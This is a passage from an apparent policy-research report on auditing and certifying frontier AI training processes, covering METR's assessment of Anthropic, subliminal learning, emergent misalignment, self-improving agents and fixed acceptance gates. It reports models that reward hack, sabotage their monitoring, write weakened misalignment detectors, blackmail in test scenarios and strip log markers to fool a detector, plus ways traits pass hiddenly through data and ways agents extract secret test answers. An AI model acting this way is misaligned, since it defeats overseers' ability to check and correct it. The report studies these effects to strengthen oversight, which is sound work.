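According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because these audits examine the developer, they are closer in form to an audit of a process than to a test of each new model. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 rely on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that lets development continue only if the responsible people show that they understand it.

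### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research tested how much an outsider can learn from inside a company. METR needed much of the information that an auditor of the research process would want, though it did not examine compliance with any rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

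*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list includes figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using models from all developers, METR got only 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80%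 of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what the company knew. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

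METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

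METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found a simpler error. The company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It considered the report's own evidence inadequate.

### Showing a process and protecting it

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning in the November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is very important for predicting whether progress will accelerate further.

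Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

The terms of the November assessment were still better than those of a review that METR had agreed to earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but did not, and redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR also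 published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Its examples are computing power and training, which a process certificate has to cover. Anthropic's solution is to show such information to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

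This may be enough for the American public, which can judge METR by its record. The US government could also demand the full evidence, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. China could do neither, and would receive an American organisation's conclusions without the evidence Anthropic had removed to avoid helping competitors, including Chinese ones.

The two governments could instead appoint a joint panel to read everything and publish only its findings. But members with enough expertise to understand the training methods would also remember them afterwards. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this leak for any rule a program can check, but a program can't interview a researcher or detect that a company's public report is more reassuring than its private one.

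## Experiments in which an approved-looking process produced an unexpected model

An AI company could pass every check described so far and still produce a model that behaves in ways nobody intended. Researchers have produced such models on purpose, in experiments simple enough to show where the behaviour came from. In some, a model picked up another model's preferences from lists of numbers. In others, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage other work.

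### Learning to like an animal from lists of numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the first effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write data unrelated to owls. A student model trained on these data came to prefer owls too.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same steps. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and asked it to extend lists of numbers such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They kept only answers made up of three-digit numbers and separators. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of those answers, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained copy often answered "cat".

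Besides teachers with a favourite animal, Cloud and colleagues used misaligned teachers, which gave harmful answers, and their students became misaligned too. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models picked up violent tendencies from data with no references to violence.

Training on any list of numbers might shift a model's preferences a little, so the experiments need controls. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained control students on numbers from an unmodified model. They worked mostly with Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

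In Pythia, much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues drew new random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's, and students trained on these still showed 40–92% of the original effect. In OLMo, another family of models, students showed only 5–36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order of the numbers probably matters more in some models. An inspector could read every list without finding any mention of an animal.

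### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about teacher and student models that start from identical weights. A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the idea. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for owls is 2a + b, and its tendency to write the number 7 is a + b.

Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.2 and b to 0.1, so its liking for owls becomes 0.5. As a side effect, its tendency to write 7 rises to 0.3. The student then learns to write 7 as often as the teacher does. Both of the student's weights affect this tendency equally, so training raises each to 0.15. The student's liking for owls is then 2 × 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.45, although it has never seen the word "owl".

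The general argument is similar. Suppose training moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Its outputs on some prompt then change by about Jd, where J records how strongly each weight affects each output. A student that takes one small training step towards those outputs moves its own weights by s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

d · s = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

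so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt was about. The theorem does not say how far the student moves, and it covers only a small step.

The transfer also depends on J being the same for both models. If the student's liking for owls were a − b instead, the same training on the number 7 would leave it at 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the two models started from different random weights.

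### Transfer between different models

Later experiments found some. Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, and the size and design of the models:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
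| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are percentage-point increases in the probability of the teacher's animal. Chance would very rarely produce so many successful students in any of these rows, but most of the gains between different models are tiny. In Pythia, the largest of these gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability. Exceptions include a gain of 61 points between two models with different starting weights and data order.

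A model can also be good at passing on a preference even if it is bad at acquiring one. Tang and colleagues compared versions of Pythia from different stages of pretraining. One version learned little from any teacher but, as a teacher, influenced later versions more strongly than it influenced itself. A failed transfer between one pair of models is therefore weak evidence that the next pair will be safe.

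### A fragile effect that is easy to miss

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is mostly a product of LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets its size. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights (16 million numbers), a rank-8 addition consists of two strips of 4,000 by 8 (64,000 numbers). Nief and colleagues found that transfer grew with rank at first, then shrank, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later produced transfer in Pythia-160M while training all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary, at least in a small model.

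The effect also depended on the wording around a question. Nief and colleagues trained one student with an opening instruction identifying it as ChatGPT. With the same instruction at test time, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite animal. Without it, 13.0% did, not far above the unmodified model's 8.9%.

This fragility makes accidental transfer less likely, because many conditions have to be right. It also makes transfer harder to detect. An inspector who left out the instruction would have concluded that the student was almost normal.

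### A misaligned teacher and harmless text

An AI company is more likely to have one model write or grade ordinary text for training the next than to have it write lists of numbers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied the use of ordinary text in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, with models of 7 to 14 billion weights. They made each teacher model misaligned by training it on one narrow kind of bad answer. In one example, a user who feels better asks about stopping an antidepressant, and the answer encourages them to simply stop.

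Each student started as a copy of the model before this bad training. It then learned from the teacher on 240 ordinary prompts, on subjects from cooking to history. Another AI model removed any of the teacher's answers that looked misaligned. Askin and colleagues tried three ways of teaching:

| Model | Misaligned answers, Qwen3-14B | Misaligned answers, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.8% | 46.5% |
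| Student that imitates the teacher's filtered answers | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| Student that matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word fragment in those answers | 39.7% | 36.0% |
| Student that writes its own answers while the teacher scores them | 38.9% | 36.5% |

In the last row, the student writes every answer it trains on, and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given to each word fragment the student chose. Removing the student's misaligned answers before they could affect its weights made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the misalignment rate was 39.6% with this filter and 39.3% without it.

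Askin and colleagues also varied the text while keeping the same teacher. With a Qwen teacher and a Qwen student, they used answers written by Qwen, OLMo and Llama models, each misaligned in the same way. The students' misalignment rates were 62.4%, 59.9% and 58.9%. The teacher and student shared a base model and only the writer came from another family, so this does not show transfer between model families. It is compatible with the results of Cloud and colleagues, because the pairs that failed there did not share a base model. Tang and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer between different models. They had teachers score text that the students wrote, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, some of them from different families.

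The teacher model affected the student's misalignment more than the training text did. When a misaligned teacher supplied probabilities for correct reference answers to 2,000 mathematics problems, the student's misalignment rate on medical and sports questions rose from 6.7% to an average of 21.8%. When a safe teacher supplied probabilities for openly harmful answers, the rate in misaligned Llama students fell from 75.3% to 3.3%. An inspector who judged these runs by their text would have approved the training that increased misalignment and rejected the training that reduced it.

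### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user became misaligned on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Some of the models endorsed rule by AI or extremist politics.

These models were trained on deliberately bad examples, but in November 2025 researchers at Anthropic showed that reward hacking could have a similar effect. According to CyberScoop, they taught a pretrained model to pass coding exercises without solving the underlying problems. In test scenarios, the model then cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and tried to disrupt its own monitoring. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder.

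The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, an ordinary form of safety training guided by people's ratings of answers. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. An inspector who tested it only in conversation would probably have passed it.

As Askin and colleagues note, Anthropic found that filtering out the episodes with reward hacking did not remove the later misalignment. The result resembles subliminal learning because the remaining data looked clean.

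Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers directly into its code. A system prompt hinted at these tricks. In runs where the model learned to reward hack, it did so almost 100% of the time by the end of training.

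The researchers then measured misalignment in unrelated scenarios. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can invent a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misalignment. The five reward-hacking runs had combined misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36, well above those of models trained on a repaired version of the same tasks. Scores did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

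### Changing one instruction

The most effective remedy Anthropic tested was to change how the prompt described the task, which researchers call inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still cheated, but its misalignment scores were similar to those of models that never learned to cheat.

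A plausible explanation is that the original model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character. Training that rewards cheating would then strengthen the other traits of that character too, but less so if the model's instructions permit the cheating.

Both kinds of run used the same code, programming problems and graders, so a certificate that covered only these would not have distinguished between the two kinds of run. A certificate would therefore have to cover the exact wording of the training prompts, and a rule that let agents rephrase them freely would be risky.

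Inoculation prompting doesn't always work, and the wider misalignment it is meant to prevent doesn't always appear. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Researchers have trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack on a varied set of coding tasks and seen almost no wider misalignment, but both models became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Knowing that a training recipe rewards cheating is therefore not enough to predict what else the model will learn.

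### A model that gave the right answers before training

Inoculation prompts have to be present during training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could instead prepare a model beforehand. They created about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests, and trained the model on them before the programming tasks.

At that point, the preparation seemed to have worked. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied this view to related questions, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. But after the programming tasks, the four prepared runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than those of the five unprepared runs. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the preparation made no difference, the chance of these four scoring highest is 1/126, or about 0.8%.

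Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association they were meant to break. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with ethical views that the model had not previously connected to it, and the models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Documents may therefore be better at creating a new association than at replacing an old one.

This is a problem for inheritance, which assumes that a good model and an approved recipe will produce a good successor. An inspector could examine a model thoroughly, find the desired beliefs, and still be wrong about what further training would do to it.

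### Predicting goals from the training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested how well an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. Brown and Young trained 298 small agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Many agents trained in two stages with different goals. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes for each pair.

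The agents mostly chose consistently between the objects in unfamiliar pairs, though training had given them no reason to. Brown and Young used each agent's choices in some of the pairs to give every object a score for that agent. The scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Early goals often survived later training. To explain this, Brown and Young treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, such as its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a target T. In the simplest version, where agents learn all features equally easily, one stage changes the list of feature values w to

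w + ((T − φ · w) / |φ|²) φ

where φ has a 1 for every feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature.

Suppose T is 2 and the first goal is a red cross. Red and cross each get a value of 1. The second goal is a red diamond, which is already worth 1 because it is red. Training has to add only 1 more, and splits it equally between red and diamond, so red ends at 1.5, cross at 1 and diamond at 0.5. A red diamond is now worth 2, but a red cross is worth 2.5. Under Brown and Young's rule for choices, an agent offered both would pick the red cross about 62% of the time, even though the second stage rewarded only red diamonds. An inspector who knew only the latest objective would expect the agent to prefer the red diamond.

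Their full model also includes how easily agents learn each feature and which features they confuse. It has 57 adjustable numbers, compared with the 4.8 million weights in each agent. When Brown and Young fitted these numbers only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two. It did better than a version based only on the last stage. A version without the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, although reversing the order clearly changed some agents.

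This partly supports process certification. If a developer keeps the whole training history, inspectors may be able to learn how that kind of training shapes behaviour and apply the pattern to new models. But Brown and Young needed to watch many similar agents to find the 57 numbers, and could not have read them from the training code. They also used only one maze task, one type of network and at most two stages. If an agent invents a new training method for a language model, inspectors will have no comparable set of earlier models to study.

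### How much carries over to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and several measured only trivial traits, such as a favourite animal. Askin and colleagues used teacher models that were misaligned in about half of their test answers. A company would probably notice such a teacher, and these results don't show what a teacher that misbehaves once in 10,000 answers would pass on to its students. Frontier developers also mix data from many sources and add safety training, which could weaken an inherited trait or, as Anthropic found with reward hacking, hide it.

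The experiments with teachers also stop after one generation. In the strongest case for Qwen3-14B, the student's misalignment rate was about 80% of the teacher's. If that ratio held each time a student became the next teacher, the rate would fall from 49.8% to about 5% after ten generations, contrary to the worry that misalignment compounds. But the ratio might change, and a successor that also learned to reward hack could acquire new misalignment from its own training.

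Anthropic's experiment is closer to practice because it used coding tasks from the company's real training, though the researchers made sure the model knew about the hacks. The experiment shows that such a process can produce a broadly misaligned model, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training does.

### What a record of the process would reveal

Inspectors could not have found the problem in the number experiments by reading the data. A record of which model wrote the numbers would have led them to the teacher, and they could easily have discovered its preference for cats by asking it. In the mathematics experiment, the answers were correct and came from a published dataset, so inspectors would need a record of which model supplied the probabilities as well as who wrote the text.

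As with compilers, inspectors can use a record only to identify which earlier tool to examine. Someone still has to test the model on the right tasks. One student model, whose teacher was misaligned on medical advice, gave misaligned answers to 87.5% of requests for medical advice but to only 4.5% of requests to summarise texts about sport. Tang and colleagues also found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. Inspectors would therefore want the teacher's training history too.

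Reading the training data is still useful when the flaw is visible. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that a model could learn reward hacking when as little as 1% of the examples it imitated contained reward hacking, and that the behavior resurfaced in later reinforcement learning. At that rate, an inspector who read 300 random examples would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was affected.

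Records from the training run could also give an early warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a signal, measured on a fixed set of coding problems, that rose about 45 training steps before misalignment appeared on unrelated questions. If the developer kept saved versions of a model, inspectors could check them for this signal.

Even a complete list of models would miss some ways of shaping a successor. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment that used no teacher. Long and Paulo generated random numbers, calculated how training on each one would affect a model's preference for an animal, and set the training program to ignore some of them. This changed the animal that models named as their favourite. In their illustration, the program skips 64, which would push the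 model away from elephants, and keeps 713, which would push it towards them. A record of the data's origin would list only a random number generator, so the provenance rule would also have to cover which data the training program ignored, and who or what chose it.

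## Self-improving agents that must pass a fixed test

Inspectors can still be unsure what a model has learned even when they have a complete record of its training, so a process certificate would probably also need an acceptance test. The simplest rule would require every successor to pass the same unchanging test, and inspectors could concentrate on making that test a good one. Researchers have studied self-improving programs that work this way since at least 2003. The earliest design required a mathematical proof before each change, and later systems have used benchmarks.

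### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help.

The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot. The other, the proof searcher, works through possible rewrites and tries to prove things about them. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u, typically the total reward the program can expect over the rest of its life. The program carries out a rewrite once the searcher has proved that

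u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code)

Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for an alternative.

To prove that a rewrite is useful, the searcher must account for all the further rewrites it would lead to. One proof therefore covers many generations, which would suit a certificate well. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard.

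A proven improvement may do harm if the axioms misdescribe the environment. The machine must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber mentions a case in which a machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. It may then prove that deleting most of its software, including the proof searcher, is an improvement, and do so. Later changes would no longer need a proof.

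### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found a difficulty that remains even if all the axioms are true.

Suppose that a parent program wants to build a successor that acts only when it has proved an action safe. The parent cannot foresee every situation, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same axioms and rules as the parent, the parent has to prove that its own kind of proof is reliable. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, stands in the way. For any formal system that includes basic arithmetic, it states:

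If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

Here P is any statement, and "provable" means provable in that same system. By the theorem, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every P could prove it for "0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

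The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P is true." The proof assumes that the system has already proved that P is true if P is provable. If L were provable, the system could prove both L and the fact that L is provable. Together these would give a proof of P, which by the assumption would make P true. So if L is provable, P is true. This is what L states, so the system has now proved L, and P follows.

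The parent could still check each of the successor's proofs before allowing the action, but it would then have to follow all of the successor's reasoning, which removes much of the point of building a more capable successor. Limiting memory and time does not help either, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for bounded reasoners.

A parent agent can certify a successor that uses weaker axioms. Each generation must then use weaker axioms than the one before, so a parent with 20 levels of axioms to spare could start a line of at most 20 generations. People could examine the last generation from outside and grant it new axioms, but that amounts to a fresh audit.

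### Later answers to the obstacle

Most later work replaces certainty with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in the long run, learns to trust its own later probabilities.

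Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that an agent following updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, assuming that rewards depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Such an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned which situation it was in. Under the assumption about rewards, anything the agent could gain by rewriting itself, it could also gain by behaving as the rewritten version would.

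That theorem covers an agent that plans all its actions at once, so it never has to trust its later decisions. A more realistic agent decides as it goes, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, even though pressing green twice would pay more. Demski and colleagues can prove their result for this kind of agent only by assuming that such coordination failures do not arise, an assumption they call unjustifiable.

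These theorems are about whether an ideal agent would want to change itself. A developer could not apply them to a trained language model, which has no axioms to inspect and no known utility function. Demski and colleagues say that the theorems are still far from giving much practical advice.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates changes with coding benchmarks instead of proofs. To show why proof is impractical, it gives the example of adding a tool, such as code search, to a coding agent. Nobody can work out from axioms whether the tool will help, because that depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained.

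The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of all its working descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the resulting child on 10 tasks, on 50 more if it passes those, and on a further 140 if it is among the best so far. Only the agent's tools and way of working change, while the language model inside it and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay the same.

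After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Current agents do far better, but the system showed that testing could drive repeated self-modification. Many of the gains carried over to tasks the agents had not practised. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

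A child agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Twice in the final agent's line of descent, a child scored lower than its parent and later had better descendants. A rule that each generation must improve on the last would have discarded both. Developers would therefore have a reason to resist a strict acceptance test, or to keep rejected models and continue building from them.

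In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests. Their detector looked for markers that the agent's software wrote into the log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, without solving the problem. The detector was intact, but it relied on evidence that the agent could change.

Later systems have measured success differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent on its descendants' results as well as its own, because an agent that does well on the current test does not always produce the best descendants.

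### Choosing from many candidates

As with the intensive-care alarm, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1% of bad candidates. If agents submit 300 bad candidates whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If agents submit 300 bad candidates to a test that wrongly passes 1% of bad candidates, three will pass on average. If the agents also submit ten good candidates and the test passes them all, three of the 13 approved models, or nearly a quarter, will be bad. To reduce the chance of approving any of the 300 bad candidates to 5%, the test must wrongly pass no more than about one bad candidate in 5,850.

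Candidates from the same process, like successive generations, may share faults, so their test results are rarely independent. Agents that see their scores and adjust are a bigger concern because they keep whatever raises the score, including changes that exploit weaknesses in the test. The rate of wrong passes will therefore tend to rise as they work.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved less on the full Polyglot benchmark than on the 50 tasks used during its search. On those 50 tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24.0 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original agent and the best new one on the full benchmark, the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. The original agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. Part of the gain on the 50 tasks was probably luck, since the system had picked the agent that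 did best on them.

### ReSI and its fixed gate

A more recent system applies a fixed test to safety training. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, try to make language models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to carry out harmful requests. The search procedure and the tests stay the same in every round, while the model changes. Each round has three stages:

1. Three automated attack methods try to jailbreak the current model, and the system keeps the attacks that succeed.
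2. The system tries combinations of attack data and safety-training methods in short training runs, and keeps up to two of the most promising.
3. It trains these at full scale and revises the training recipe if a candidate fails the test. Of the candidates that pass, the one with the largest safety gain becomes the current model for the next round.

If no candidate passes, the loop stops and the system keeps the last accepted model. The loop also stops after three rounds. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, suggests changes to the recipes, but separate software runs the training and applies the test.

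Zheng and colleagues call the test a Pareto gate, after the idea that a change should improve one thing without making others worse. Let M₀ be the original model, Mₜ the current one and M a candidate. M passes if

attack success(M) < attack success(Mₜ)

benign compliance(M) ≥ benign compliance(M₀) − 3 points

instruction following(M) ≥ instruction following(M₀) − 3 points

Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers fully. Without this condition, a model could pass by refusing everything. Because the gate compares each candidate with M₀, small losses cannot add up over the rounds. The FDA likewise compares updated devices with the original. The gate applies a looser rule when the current model already resists over 95% of the ordinary attacks. It then measures improvement on a harder set and allows ordinary attacks to succeed up to 2 points more often than they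 did against Mₜ. That allowance could add up, although the three-round limit keeps the total small.

Zheng and colleagues tested ReSI on four models:

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Ministral-3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Safin-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted rounds | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 11.1% → 0.5% | 85.2% → 2.6% | 35.2% → 0.7% | 2.1% → 0.4% |
| Successful attacks, X-Teaming | 80.5% → 17.0% | 100% → 27.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 64.8% → 43.4% |
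| Harmless requests answered | 96.0% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |
| Instructions followed | 94.5% → 93.2% | 86.5% → 84.8% | 95.8% → 93.7% | 90.1% → 88.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83.8% → 86.9% | 71.2% → 66.2% | 87.4% → 88.4% | 72.2% → 73.7% |

The best evidence that the improvement is real comes from X-Teaming, an attack method in which several AI agents adapt their approach over a conversation. ReSI did not use X-Teaming for training or in the gate. The attacks' average success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. By comparison, 56.7% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of four leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested. However, about a third of the attacks worked against ReSI's models even after they had passed every round.

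The gate allowed only small losses on what it measured. All four models became 1.3 to 2.1 points worse at following instructions. For two of them, the share of harmless requests they answered fell by 2.8 points, just inside the 3 points allowed. Ministral lost 5 points on science questions, which the gate did not test.

The gate also used small samples. By default it checks benign compliance on 50 requests, so one extra refusal costs 2 points and two cost 4. Suppose that the original model answers all 50, and a candidate would refuse 5% of all such requests. The candidate's true loss is larger than the gate allows, but it passes if it refuses at most one of the 50, which has a probability of

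0.95^50 + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95^49 ≈ 0.28

By default, ReSI can test up to 16 fully trained candidates at the gate in each round. If all 16 had this fault and their results were independent, at least one would almost certainly pass that condition.

In Qwen's second round, a fully trained candidate failed the gate because its instruction following had dropped by 6 points. ReSI then used the failed model as the starting point for reinforcement learning, and the resulting model passed and was adopted. A certificate that recorded only approved models would omit the rejected model from the adopted model's ancestry.

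GPT-4o judged whether attacks had succeeded in collecting the training data, in the gate and in the final evaluation, including X-Teaming. If GPT-4o regularly misses some kind of harmful answer, ReSI could have trained models to give such answers, and none of these tests would have revealed it.

### Held-out tests and fresh tests

The usual defence against lucky or overfitted candidates is a held-out test, which developers keep away from the system they are training. The test works well once, but if developers use the results to choose between candidates, the chosen one's score is no longer an unbiased estimate of its performance. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem in part of their evaluation, because they had also used the harder attack set and some of the harmless requests and instructions in the final tests to select the models.

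Agents can learn the answers to a test without seeing the questions. Suppose a secret test has 50 yes-or-no questions and reports only the total score. An agent can submit a set of answers, then change one at a time and see whether the total goes up or down. After about 50 submissions, it will know every answer. Reporting only pass or fail slows this down, but each result still gives away some information. A test that never changes will therefore become less reliable with each generation of agents that uses it.

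Drawing new questions for each candidate solves much of this problem. Inspectors could keep the subjects, the method of drawing questions and the pass mark fixed. They could run the original model on the same questions, so that a harder or easier set would not distort the comparison. Requiring candidates to pass two separate sets would also reduce the role of luck. If a bad candidate has an independent 1% chance of passing each set, it has a 0.01% chance of passing both, and the chance that at least one of 300 bad candidates passes falls from 95% to about 3%.

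Adding more questions of the same type will not expose a fault that this type of question cannot detect. For example, a model may behave well whenever it recognises a test. If one in 1,000 bad candidates has such a fault, there is about a 26% chance that a batch of 300 bad candidates contains at least one that will pass every version of the test. To find these faults, inspectors need a different kind of test, preferably with a different judge.

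Writing good questions also takes time. If inspectors use AI to write them, they need to know where that AI came from, for the same reason they need to know which model graded a successor's training.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

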